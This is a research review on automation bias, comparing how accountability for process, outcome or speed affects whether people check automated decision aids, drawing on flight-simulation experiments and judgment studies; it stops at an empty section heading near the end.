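# Process, outcome or speed: which kind of accountability makes people check automated decision aids

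## What it means to answer for a process, an outcome or speed

An automated decision aid alerts a person to events or recommends a decision, but the person decides. Airline cockpits have aids that announce engine faults, and hospitals have aids that suggest diagnoses. These aids are right most of the time. When they are wrong, the person in charge is supposed to catch the error, but often misses it because they have stopped looking at anything except the aid.

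Researchers use the term "automation bias" for relying on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. One proposed remedy is to make people answer for their work. An employer can ask them how they reached a decision, whether it proved right, or how quickly they made it, and they may behave quite differently depending on which of these they want to do well on. Only one known experiment, from 2000, compares several such targets among people working with an automated aid, and it has no group that answers purely for process. Much of the remaining evidence comes from judgment tasks without any aid, so it matters which kind of task each finding comes from.

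### Two ways of leaning on an aid

Automation bias shows up as two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses an event because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice although better information contradicts it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes commission errors by pilots on a simulated flight. The alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway, then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

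The pilots skipped verification, which means comparing the aid's output with independent information before acting on it. People can be at fault for ignoring such information only if it exists, and Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, make this condition part of the concept. In their account, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias only if the instruments visibly disagree with it. They also separate a weak form, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees it and follows the aid anyway. A demand to check is aimed at the weak form and might do nothing for the strong one. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines the bias more loosely as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations,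 which leaves open whether the person checked other information.

An experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999 provides the baseline for how much an aid changes what people notice. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges for readings in the red zone and a map for waypoints, and pressed a button whenever one of these events occurred. There were 100 events in all. Half the students had only the gauges and the map. The other half also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended the response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others, so it was 94% reliable in each respect and right on the remaining 88. The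 experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

On the six events that the aid did not flag, the aided students missed 2.44 on average. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one of them followed none. (The discussion in Skitka's report puts the aided group's accuracy on the unflagged events at 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six works out at 59%. Aviation Today, reporting the journal version, gives 41% missed, which fits.)

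These students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing on average that it caught about 81% of events, well below the true figure. Those who guessed a higher failure rate made fewer errors, but the group as a whole still followed most of the aid's bad advice.

Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. On the 88 events where the aid was right, they gave 83.03 correct responses against 71.85, a gain of about 11. On the other 12, they gave about 6 fewer. If those rates held, the aid would stop improving overall scores only once it failed on roughly one event in five. Telling people to ignore the aid would therefore lower their scores here. It would be more useful for them to use the aid and still check the gauges.

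However, the participants were students meeting a course requirement, and no passengers were at risk. The simulation in which pilots faced a false engine fire suggests that the problem is not limited to students, though it had no comparison group without an aid.

In the 1999 experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today reports that Skitka compared this to social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort when they share a task with others, with the aid as the other group member. This is only a correlation, and the students answered the questionnaire after the task, so those who had done badly may have used the aid as an excuse. Still, if people do hand responsibility to the aid, making them answer for the result or for their checking seems a natural way to give it back to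 them.

### Accountability, duty and pay

In everyday speech, accountability can mean almost any kind of conscientiousness. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it more narrowly as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify their conduct, and another can ask questions and pass judgement. Consequences must be possible but need not follow. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, use much the same elements but focus on whether the person who has to answer expects that they may be evaluated and asked for an explanation, whether or not either happens. Here, accountability means the expectation of having to explain or justify one's conduct to someone who will judge it.

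Telling people they are accountable is therefore not enough to make them feel accountable. Felt accountability is how accountable a person believes they are, whatever they have been told. An experimenter can tell every participant that they will be interviewed, and some will not take it seriously. Participants in the comparison group may assume that the experimenter is watching them. Unless someone asks participants how accountable they felt, a null result could mean either that accountability has no effect or that nobody felt accountable.

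Responsibility, unlike accountability, means having the duty itself. Hall and colleagues note that several researchers distinguish the two by the external audience, which accountability requires and responsibility does not. A second experiment in Skitka's report shows that a duty alone can have little effect. It put 144 students, alone or in pairs, on the same flight task with a fallible aid. Some were told that they could verify the aid's directives against the map and gauges, and others that they had to. Those who could verify followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directives, and those who had to followed 3.31, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Printing the word "Verify" beside each directive had no detectable effect, and neither did adding a second crew member to share the monitoring. Only training that explained omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them,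 reduced commission errors, to 2.59. None of these measures changed omission errors. The students who were told they had to verify did not have to justify to anyone how they had carried out that instruction.

Payment by results is also a separate matter. A bonus for right answers gives a person a reason to be right, and it asks for no explanation. Vieider (2008), in *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability*, pulled the two apart in an experiment with 166 people and no automated aid. Some participants expected an interview about their choices, while others answered anonymously. Within each of these groups, some had a chance of winning real money that depended on what they chose, and the rest received only a fixed fee. One task presented the same gamble twice, first as a possible gain and then as a possible loss, so that a consistent person would choose the same way both times. Here is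 the share of people who switched:

| | Fixed fee only | Chance of real winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 56% | 52% |
| Interview to come | 40% | 37% |

Expecting an interview reduced switching, but money did not. Money made people less willing to gamble to avoid a loss, while accountability had no overall effect on that measure. People who expected an interview also took almost seven minutes longer to complete the questionnaire, which fits with their having thought harder but is a drawback in any job where time is short.

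Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that in several experiments on outcome accountability the participants never met an interviewer and only earned bonuses for good results. Those experiments tested the effect of pay, so they are evidence about accountability only if the two work alike, and Vieider's results give some reason to doubt that they do.

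### Four approvals and three ways to judge them

Suppose a reviewer in a benefits office approves a claim that an automated aid recommended paying. The reviewer may or may not have checked the recommendation against the payslips and bank statements in the claimant's file, and the recommendation may be right or wrong. A supervisor has to decide which of these four cases count as good work.

Under process accountability, the supervisor judges only how the reviewer reached the decision. Under outcome accountability, the supervisor judges only whether the decision proved right. Under speed accountability, the supervisor judges how quickly the reviewer decides, or how many claims they clear. Patil and colleagues observe that most real systems mix process and outcome accountability but lean towards one of them.

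| The approval | Process | Outcome | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the file, aid right | Pass | Pass | Pass if quick |
| Checked the file, aid wrong | Pass | Fail | Pass if quick |
| Did not check, aid right | Fail | Pass | Pass if quick |
| Did not check, aid wrong | Fail | Fail | Pass if quick |

The process and outcome columns differ in the two middle rows. In the second row, suppose the claimant forged a payslip well enough to fool both the aid and a careful reader. The reviewer did everything that could reasonably be asked, but the office still paid a bad claim, so a supervisor who looks only at outcomes counts it as a failure. In the third row, the reviewer opened nothing and the aid happened to be right, so the same supervisor is satisfied. *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column for statisticians in Amstat News, calls the careful loss a "bad beat" and the careless win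 "dumb luck". It treats dumb luck as more dangerous because it teaches people to repeat a bad decision. With an aid as reliable as the one in the 1999 experiment, a reviewer who never checks would usually be right through dumb luck.

The speed column has the same entry in every row because speed accountability doesn't depend on whether the person checked or on the result. It still favors not checking, because reading a file takes minutes and unchecked approvals are more likely to be fast enough to pass. Speed is an example of a narrow goal, where a person answers for one measured part of a job while other parts go unmeasured.

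Accountability for process looks the fairest of the three, but it is hard to apply because supervisors usually know how a claim turned out when they judge the reviewer's process. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave people descriptions of other people's decisions and their results, and asked them to rate, among other things, the quality of the thinking. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of these experiments with 692 participants. Each read about a heart patient facing an operation that kills 8% of those who have it. Either the patient or the physician decided to go ahead, and the operation then succeeded or failed. The odds and the expected benefit were the same in every version. Participants rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded, by roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations,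 and the effect persisted among those who believed that outcomes should not count. Neither study involved an automated aid, but if supervisors judge reviewers' decisions as these participants judged the decision to operate, reviewers who are supposed to answer for their process will in practice be judged partly on luck.

What counts as "checked" also matters. Suppose the reviewer opens the file, sees an income above the limit, and approves anyway, assuming the aid must be using information the reviewer lacks. This is the strong form of automation bias. A supervisor who checks only whether the reviewer opened the file would accept the approval, but one who asks the reviewer for reasons probably would not.

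All four cases are approvals, so the table leaves out the opposite mistake. Overreliance is accepting the aid's wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting its right output. Imagine 100 recommendations of which 94 are right. A reviewer who approves everything makes six errors, all of them overreliance. A reviewer who rejects everything has no overreliance at all and makes 94 errors. Now suppose that a new accountability rule halves the wrong approvals, from six to three, and also makes nervous reviewers turn down ten claims that the aid was right about. Total errors go from six to thirteen, and a study that counted only wrong approvals would report a success. (Whether thirteen errors are really worse than six depends on what each kind costs. Paying a bad claim and refusing a good one do different harm to different people.)

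Underreliance also occurs in practice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err discount its advice even where it outperforms them. The 1999 experiment provides little evidence about underreliance. Its aided students responded correctly to about 83 of the 88 events on which the aid was right, and the count does not separate rejections of good advice from slow responses or wrong button presses.

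## The experiment that compared accountability targets directly

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) a year after their baseline study. The experiment tested whether people make fewer omission and commission errors when they expect to answer for their work, and whether it matters what they have to answer for. In it, 181 non-pilots each flew five trials of a simulated flight with a fallible automated aid.

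The experimenters told one group that nobody was recording their performance. They told four other groups to expect an interview in which they would have to justify one aspect of their work: overall performance, accuracy on the waypoints and gauges, response speed, or tracking, which meant keeping a moving target centred with a joystick. Everyone had the aid, and all four accountable groups expected an interview, so any differences among those four should come from what they had to justify.

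### The task and the second monitor

Skitka's NASA report describes the version of the flight task used in the 1999 experiment. The screen was divided into quadrants, with the aid's messages at the top left, the tracking target at the top right, the gauges at the bottom left and the map at the bottom right. The target never stopped moving, so it needed the most constant attention. When the aircraft symbol passed a triangle on the map, the participant pressed one of two buttons, depending on whether the triangle was red or blue. If a single gauge was in the red zone, the participant pressed that gauge's button, and if three were in the red at once, the participant pressed a reset button. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds without a response, and the participant had then missed the event.

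The experimenters counted an omission error only if the participant did nothing, because any button press, even a wrong one, showed that the participant had noticed the event. They counted a commission error whenever the response matched the aid's wrong directive. These scores don't record what participants looked at. A student who obeyed a false gauge warning might never have glanced at the gauge, or might have seen that it was normal and pressed the button anyway. An error count therefore combines the weak and strong forms of automation bias.

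The 2000 experiment had a second monitor on which participants could verify the aid's advice, so the experimenters could measure checking separately from errors. In principle, they could find people who checked often and still followed bad advice, or people who rarely checked and still avoided errors. A count of checks doesn't measure how carefully someone read what they found.

The measure is also more directly relevant to commission errors than to omission errors. When the aid misses an event, it gives no advice, so there is nothing to verify. To catch the event, a person has to watch the gauges and the map unprompted.

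### Who checked and who did not

Participants who expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors and verified the aid's advice more often. Those who expected to justify their speed or their tracking verified it even less often than the group who thought nobody was recording them, plausibly because checking took time and attention away from what they had to justify.

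| Had to justify | Nearest kind of accountability | Checking, compared with the unrecorded group |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | Mixed | More |
| Accuracy on waypoints and gauges | Outcome | More |
| Speed of response | Speed | Less |
| Tracking | Outcome, for one part of the job | Less |

Expecting an interview was therefore not enough to make people check. If it had made them more careful about everything, all four accountable groups would have checked more than the unrecorded group, but two of them checked less. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, quotes the 2000 paper's description of accountability as "pressure to attend to more information" and to combine it in more complicated ways. This would be an awkward definition, because it would exclude the speed and tracking groups, which consulted less information but faced the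 same kind of interview as the other accountable groups.

The accuracy group checked more, which is also mildly surprising, because people who answer only for results can do fairly well by blindly following a reliable aid. They could not know in advance which messages were wrong, and may have wanted to avoid being caught out by the few that were.

Accountability also reduced missed events, which other remedies had not. In the second experiment in Skitka's report, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not flag, and even the training that reduced commission errors did not reduce these misses. Holding people accountable for accuracy or for overall performance reduced both kinds of error, though it would take a single experiment with all of these remedies to show that accountability works better than training.

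The abstract of the 2000 paper gives the direction of these effects but not their size. An even split of the 181 participants would put about 36 in each group. A comparison between two groups of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two-thirds of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. Going by the spread of scores in Skitka's second experiment, that difference is about 1.2 wrong directives out of six, roughly the gain from training people about the errors. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller difference between the accuracy group and the overall-performance group, so the improvement in both is weak evidence that the two targets work equally well.

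Other experiments with automated aids offer some evidence that accountability reduces errors, but they don't compare targets in this way. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported studies of two populations in a simulated cockpit. Participants who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance showed less automation bias, but people who feel accountable may be more careful to begin with. In a 1998 study, telling professional pilots that they were accountable had no detectable effect.

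In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students search a display in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Only some of the students were accountable. Wilkins cites this experiment and the one from 2000 as evidence that accountability reduces errors. Shah and Bliss's experiment included only one kind of accountability, so it cannot show whether holding students accountable for something else would have worked better or worse.

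### Why people missed events and followed bad advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attribute omission errors to lapses of vigilance, in which people with an aid stop watching closely enough to notice events for themselves. They attribute commission errors to a combination of neglecting other information and believing that the aid's judgement is superior.

People can make commission errors because they don't look at a gauge, or because they look and still trust the aid over it. It matters how much each contributes to these errors. Knowing they will have to explain themselves may get people to look at the gauge, but it may do less to change the decisions of those who have already looked, because they can tell the interviewer why they followed the aid.

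In the NASA report, Skitka attributed commission errors in the flight task mainly to people not seeking out the gauge readings. The evidence came from three studies using written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear reactor. In each scenario, a computer and a set of gauges pointed to different actions, and participants read how reliable each source was before choosing between them. In the aircraft scenario, participants chose the more reliable source regardless of the risk. None of the three studies found an overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people do not discount gauge readings when they are right in front of them.

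However, the scenarios made it hard for a belief in the computer's superiority to have any effect. It is difficult to keep assuming that a computer knows best after reading that it is 80% reliable and the gauges are 90% reliable. People using a real aid rarely have such figures for every decision.

Participants also varied widely around the averages. In the reactor study, a participant who always followed the gauges scored −1 and one who always followed the computer scored +1. The mean was 0.04, but scores were spread evenly over the whole range. Some of this spread came from which source recommended shutting the reactor down. The average was 0.36 when the computer recommended it and −0.38 when the gauges did. People tended to follow whichever source told them to act, especially when doing nothing might endanger public health.

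A preference for action could account for some commission errors in the flight task as well. A false gauge warning tells the participant to press a button, while the gauge itself gives no reason to press anything. Someone who sees both and presses may simply feel that an unnecessary press is the safer mistake. That person doesn't need to have any special faith in the aid. (It would not explain cases in which the aid and the gauges called for different buttons, since both then required action.)

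The 1999 experiment provides some evidence about students' beliefs, but that evidence is hard to interpret. Students who thought the aid helped them respond more accurately made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors. But their belief was reasonable, because the aid did make students more accurate overall. Every student in the aided group also correctly recalled that the gauges and the map were accurate. If they believed the aid's judgement was superior, they probably acted on that belief under pressure and would not have endorsed it if asked to compare the aid with the gauges.

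A measure of verification can help show how many wrong directives people followed after verifying them. More checking would prevent most commission errors if that number were small, but would leave a large share in place if it were large. In the 2000 experiment, the groups that verified more also followed fewer wrong directives, which fits the view that people often fail to check. But the experimenters assigned people to accountability targets and let them decide how much to check. Having to answer for accuracy might have made people both check more often and take what they saw more seriously, in which case the extra checking would explain only part of the difference in errors.

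### What the interview added

The unrecorded group is an imperfect comparison because it differed from the accountable groups in two ways. Its members thought that nobody was recording their performance, and they did not expect an interview. People who believe their data won't be used may not try very hard. If so, part of the apparent benefit of accountability is just the normal effort of participants who think the study counts. The speed and tracking groups checked even less, though, so the unrecorded group was still doing some checking.

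Wilkins points out that the researcher may also have influenced participants in earlier accountability experiments by acting as an authority figure and being present throughout, since people tend to comply with authority figures. Wilkins therefore posed as an uninformed research assistant in an experiment with 40 students. Half of them read on a training slide that an expert would interview them afterwards and that they would have to justify their strategies. The others heard that a hard-drive fault had stopped the computer from collecting data, and Wilkins left an unplugged drive next to the computer to make the story believable. All the students then spent 16 minutes scheduling patients in a simulated hospital. A computer agent ran a second hospital, and the students could give it some of their doctors, nurses and surgeons.

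| Average per student | Expected an interview | Thought no data were collected |
|---|---|---|
| Staff given to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients the agent treated | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients the student treated | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Both hospitals together | 137.55 | 135.8 |

The students who expected an interview were more generous to the agent and treated fewer patients themselves. The difference in the combined total could have been due to chance. Expecting an interview can therefore change what people do even without an obvious authority figure, but here it mostly shifted patients from one hospital to the other. The agent was a partner and offered no advice to check, so the experiment is not evidence about verification. The comparison group also believed that their results would not be recorded, which is the same weakness as in the 2000 experiment.

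Wilkins also asked the students how prepared they were to justify their decisions. Those who expected an interview gave slightly lower ratings, 5.55 against 5.95 on a seven-point scale, a difference that chance could easily explain. These ratings may be a poor measure of how accountable the students felt, because a person who expects a searching interview can feel badly prepared for it, while someone who expects no interview can feel confident because nobody will test their answers.

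A more basic objection to the 2000 experiment is that telling people they will have to justify their accuracy also gives them the goal of being accurate. Goal-setting theory in psychology holds that people with a specific, demanding goal try harder than people with a vague one, and direct their attention to whatever serves that goal. The accuracy group might have checked more because they knew what to aim for, and they might have checked just as much if nobody had mentioned an interview.

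This fits the differences among the accountable groups well. People checked more when their goal required it and less when checking interfered with their goal. The interview alone cannot explain those differences, because all four groups expected to be interviewed.

The overall-performance group's results are harder to explain by goal-setting. "Overall performance" is a very vague goal, yet this group also checked more and made fewer errors. One plausible reason is that they expected an interview. The phrase may also have reminded participants that the gauges and waypoints counted as well as the tracking, which would again be the effect of a goal. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the only group without an interview also believed that their work was unrecorded.

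Skitka's second experiment gives some reason to doubt that a goal is enough. The experimenters stressed to all 144 participants that their job was to perform accurately, but did not ask anyone to justify their performance. Participants still followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives. This evidence is indirect, since the experiment doesn't show how many wrong directives participants would have followed without the message about accuracy. General encouragement to be accurate may also be too weak to count as the kind of goal the theory describes.

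A better test would vary the goal and the interview separately, much as Vieider did with money and interviews. Some participants would be given the goal of accuracy and work anonymously, while others would have the same goal but expect to justify their results. If both groups checked equally often, the interview would be unnecessary. This matters to employers because setting a goal costs much less than interviewing everyone about their work.

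Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, because most of the experiments are short. Five trials on a simulator cannot show whether people would keep checking the same aid after months of using it, particularly if the interviews turned out to be easy.

### The missing process group

None of the five groups was held accountable for their reasoning alone. The accuracy group comes closest to outcome accountability, because they were accountable for responding correctly to the gauges and waypoints. But they expected to justify their accuracy to an interviewer, and a natural way to do that is to describe how they worked, such as looking at the gauge before pressing the button. They might have checked more to get the right result or to have a good explanation to give. The overall-performance group could have prepared for questions about either their results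 or how they worked.

A sixth group could have helped to separate these motives. The experimenters would have told its members that the interviewer would ask which displays they had looked at and why they had accepted or rejected the aid's advice, and that their scores would not count. The accuracy group would also have needed a clearer explanation that the interviewer would judge them only on how many events they got right.

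If the process group had verified more often than the accuracy group and followed fewer wrong directives, that would be a good reason to judge people on their reasoning. If it had verified more often but followed just as many wrong directives, the extra checks would look like an attempt to impress the interviewer. If the two groups had done equally well, whether people have to answer for the gauges and the map at all would matter more than whether they answer for their method or their results.

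Omission errors would have been an especially useful test. An interviewer can ask about the decision a person made after each message from the aid, but if the aid misses an event and the person doesn't notice it either, there is no decision to explain. Participants preparing for questions about their decisions might have verified every message and still neglected the gauges in between. Those who answered for accuracy would know that a missed event counted against them whether or not the aid had announced it. A process-only group might therefore have made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors, unless the interviewer also planned to ask how they had kept watch between messages.

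## The case for accountability for the reasoning process

The 2000 experiment had no process group, so the case for judging a decision by its reasoning rests on other evidence. Most of that evidence comes from judgment experiments without an automated aid, and some comes from one experiment in which people shared work with an AI agent.

The argument for accountability for the reasoning process starts with someone who has to explain a decision to a person whose opinion they don't know. They can't prepare by agreeing with that person, so they have to work out what the person might object to and have an answer ready. If a reviewer in a benefits office approves a claim because the aid recommended it, the obvious objection is that the reviewer never looked at the payslips, and the easiest way to have an answer is to look at them.

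### Preparing for an unknown critic

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who developed this theory, calls the process pre-emptive self-criticism. Sluga's dissertation on accountability experiments, *Hour of Judgment*, traces it to two motives: people want approval, and they want to avoid mental effort. If they know what their audience thinks, they can satisfy both motives by agreeing. If they have already committed to a position, they put their effort into defending it, which Tetlock calls defensive bolstering. People have a reason to criticise their own thinking only if they haven't committed to a position and don't know what their audience thinks.

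People also try to avoid effort when they use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Process accountability can help only if the prospect of an awkward interview bothers people more than the extra work does.

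Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the theory on 325 people, without an automated aid. Participants gave their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. One group answered anonymously. The other three expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. One of these groups knew nothing about the other participant's views, one believed the person was liberal, and one believed the person was conservative. Half the people in each group wrote down their private thoughts before stating a position, and half did so afterwards.

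Scorers then rated the thoughts from 1 to 7 for what psychologists call integrative complexity. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric got a 1. Someone who wanted to punish terrible crimes but worried about executing the innocent got a 3, and a 5 required some account of how such considerations fit together. The average scores were:

| Expected to justify their views to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
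|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Answering to the same unknown critic raised the score by about half a point among people who had not yet taken a position and lowered it by a quarter of a point among those who had. People who knew their audience's views and had not yet taken a position moved towards those views. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, they averaged 5.49 when answering to a liberal and 4.37 when answering to a conservative, compared with 4.80 for those who answered anonymously.

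These results fit the theory well, but the improvement was modest. Even the best group averaged well below 3, the score for clearly seeing two sides of an issue.

Participants also had nothing to look up. They got better at weighing considerations they already had in mind, so this experiment is more relevant to the strong form of automation bias, in which someone sees the contrary evidence and follows the aid anyway. A person who expects to answer to an unknown critic might take that evidence more seriously, provided they haven't already decided to follow the aid. In the weak form, the person never checks the gauge, so accountability has to make them look for information. Separate evidence is needed to show that it does.

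### When to tell people, and what to leave unsaid

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Hall and colleagues summarise two of its conditions for a benefit. People must learn that they are accountable before they decide; otherwise they tend to make excuses. They must also not know what their audience prefers, or they tend to choose whatever is easiest to defend.

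In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience and be free of pressure to justify what they said or did earlier. He said all this rarely happens, and that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

None of these conditions refers directly to process, but Sluga observes that researchers who meet them often tell participants that they will have to explain how they reached their judgment. Part of the evidence for accountability in general is therefore evidence for process accountability, though these studies usually have no outcome-accountability group for comparison.

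The condition about timing may be especially important with an aid. Sluga describes a 1983 experiment in which Tetlock found that accountability reduced the primacy effect, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever information comes first, but only if participants knew before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify their judgment. An aid's recommendation is often the first thing a reviewer sees about a claim. If the same pattern holds, a supervisor who mentions the interview after the recommendation appears may be too late, even if the reviewer hasn't yet pressed a button. The 2000 flight experiment met this condition because participants knew before the aid announced anything that they would be interviewed.

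Keeping the audience's views unknown is harder because, as Wilkins notes, the audience in many real jobs is someone familiar, such as a manager. After a few conversations a reviewer will know whether the supervisor trusts the aid, and can then agree with the supervisor instead of thinking about the claim. Performance appraisal has a similar problem, in that managers who have to face their own staff inflate ratings. Sluga suggests a partial remedy, which is for the employer to make managers also answer to a second audience with different preferences. In the benefits office, this could be a second interviewer who worries about the aid's errors as much as the supervisor worries about delays.

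### Luck, guidance and stress

The most familiar argument for process accountability over outcome accountability is that it doesn't punish people for bad luck. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, set out this argument for the case of intelligence analysts, whose forecasts can fail because of events nobody could have foreseen. Advocates of process accountability consider it unfair and demoralising to blame analysts for such failures, and they expect the blame to make forecasts worse. Analysts may stick to the consensus, on the theory that their employer can't fire everyone, or they may insist that a failed forecast was right except for the timing. For people who work with an aid, the natural equivalent of the consensus is the aid's recommendation.

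Luck also makes results a poor way to find out who is checking. Suppose an aid is right 94% of the time, and a supervisor looks at how 20 of a reviewer's decisions turned out. A reviewer who accepted all 20 recommendations without checking would have a 29% chance of a perfect record (0.94^20), and with such a record would look the same as a careful colleague. A supervisor who asks how the reviewer reached each decision can learn from all 20, including those where the aid was right, as long as the answers are honest.

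*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) applies the argument about luck to AI advice. Researchers often judge whether someone was right to accept advice by whether the advice proved correct. The paper calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues against it because the grade depends on something the person could not know at the time. It proposes strategy-graded reliance instead, which means deferring to the AI when the AI can be expected to do better than the person.

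This is fairer, but it could let people off too lightly. In the 1999 flight experiment, the aid was right on 88 of 100 events, while students without it responded correctly to about 84. Those averages favor following the aid every time, but the gauges and the map were always accurate, so a student who looked at them could have caught the aid's errors. Supervisors who want people to verify need to ask about the evidence in each case, because otherwise someone who never checked could truthfully answer that the aid is usually better than they are.

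A second claimed advantage is that process accountability gives people guidance, whereas people who are accountable for outcomes must be right without being told how. Patil and colleagues give the example of health care, where process measures can identify steps that clinicians are able to change. Tetlock and Mellers quote a more detailed list from a 2007 directive for American intelligence agencies. Analysts must, among other things, describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. A similar list for people who use automated aids could start by requiring them to record what they looked at besides the recommendation.

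However, guidance probably doesn't explain the experimental results. Sluga points out that most experimenters leave the standard open and only tell participants that they will have to explain how they decided, which gives them hardly any guidance. Guidance also works against self-criticism, because the more precisely an employer describes a good process, the more reviewers know about what the audience wants and the less reason they have to imagine other objections. People may also follow detailed rules mechanically. A short list of things to check, followed by an open question about the decision, might preserve some of both benefits, but these experiments did not test that compromise.

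The third claim is that process accountability is less stressful. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, who compared the two kinds of accountability in 1996, suggested that people judged on results worry about failing for reasons beyond their control. They thought this stress makes people's thinking more rigid, while people judged on their process can feel safe as long as they use a defensible method. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Sluga knows of only one study in this literature that measured stress, and it found similar levels under both kinds of accountability.

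Having to explain oneself can also make people nervous. In the 1989 experiment, participants who expected to justify their opinions rated their nervousness at 4.30 out of 7, against 3.11 for the anonymous group, though they also reported having more fun (3.93 against 3.15). Of the three claimed advantages, only the one about luck seems strong, because it follows from how the two kinds of accountability work and doesn't depend on what people feel.

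### Experiments that compared process with outcome

The following four experiments compared people held accountable for their reasoning process with people held accountable for their results. None involved an automated aid.

Simonson and Staw (1992) studied the sunk cost effect, in which people keep putting resources into a failing project because they have already invested in it. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates studied calibration, which is how well people's stated probabilities match what happens. For a well-calibrated person, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) studied judgments of leadership potential. Dalla Via, Perego and van Rinsum (2019) used eye-tracking to measure how much participants searched for information when making an investment decision for an imaginary company.

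| Experiment | Process group, compared with the outcome group | What the outcome group expected |
|---|---|---|
| Simonson and Staw | Put fewer resources into a failing project | An interview about their results |
| Siegel-Jacobs and Yates | Gave better-calibrated probabilities | Bonuses for good results, no interview |
| Brtek and Motowidlo | Were more attentive | An interview about their results |
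| Dalla Via and colleagues | Searched harder for information | To be judged only on how close they came to the best decision |

The process group did better in all four. Sluga lists further comparisons, on subjects including negotiation, auditors' scepticism and forecasting real events, and concludes that the results favour process accountability, with some exceptions. Other experiments favour outcome accountability, particularly on tasks where people do better by forming an overall impression than by analysing each piece of information. There are also null results. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports an experiment on moral judgments, made without a decision aid, in which neither process nor outcome accountability had a significant beneficial effect.

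A more serious problem is that hardly anyone has repeated these experiments independently, which makes the long list of favourable comparisons less convincing. Sluga describes an almost complete lack of replications in this literature and cites a failed attempt by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues to reproduce Simonson and Staw's result.

Dalla Via and colleagues provide the most relevant result for verification. They found that people who answered for their process looked harder for information, as a person must to catch an aid's mistakes. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates used a related technique to track what information people acquired, but found no difference between their two groups. Their process group was still better calibrated, so its members may have made better use of the same information. This would resemble the effect on people's thoughts in the 1989 experiment, and would again help people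 more if they had already looked at the gauge.

A little evidence also comes from real jobs. Sluga cites a study by Doney and Armstrong (1996) of people who buy goods for organisations. Buyers who said they were accountable for their process also reported more effort in gathering and analysing information, while accountability for outcomes showed no such relationship. But the study relied on self-reports, and careful buyers may just be more aware of having to explain themselves.

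Li and Su (2026) extend the theory to generative AI in *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers*. They propose, as a claim for others to test, that teachers who expect to explain how they used an AI's output will do more to check it. For example, a teacher might use an AI to organise observations about several pieces of student writing, then check each observation against the students' work.

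They also cite an experiment with 269 German trainee teachers that should make supervisors cautious about relying on explanations. The trainees were practising diagnostic reasoning. Feedback from ChatGPT improved their written justifications more than fixed feedback from experts did, but didn't significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions. The experiment didn't test accountability, but it shows that people can get better at justifying decisions without getting much better at making them, and a supervisor who only hears the justifications might not notice.

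### Forty people and an AI partner

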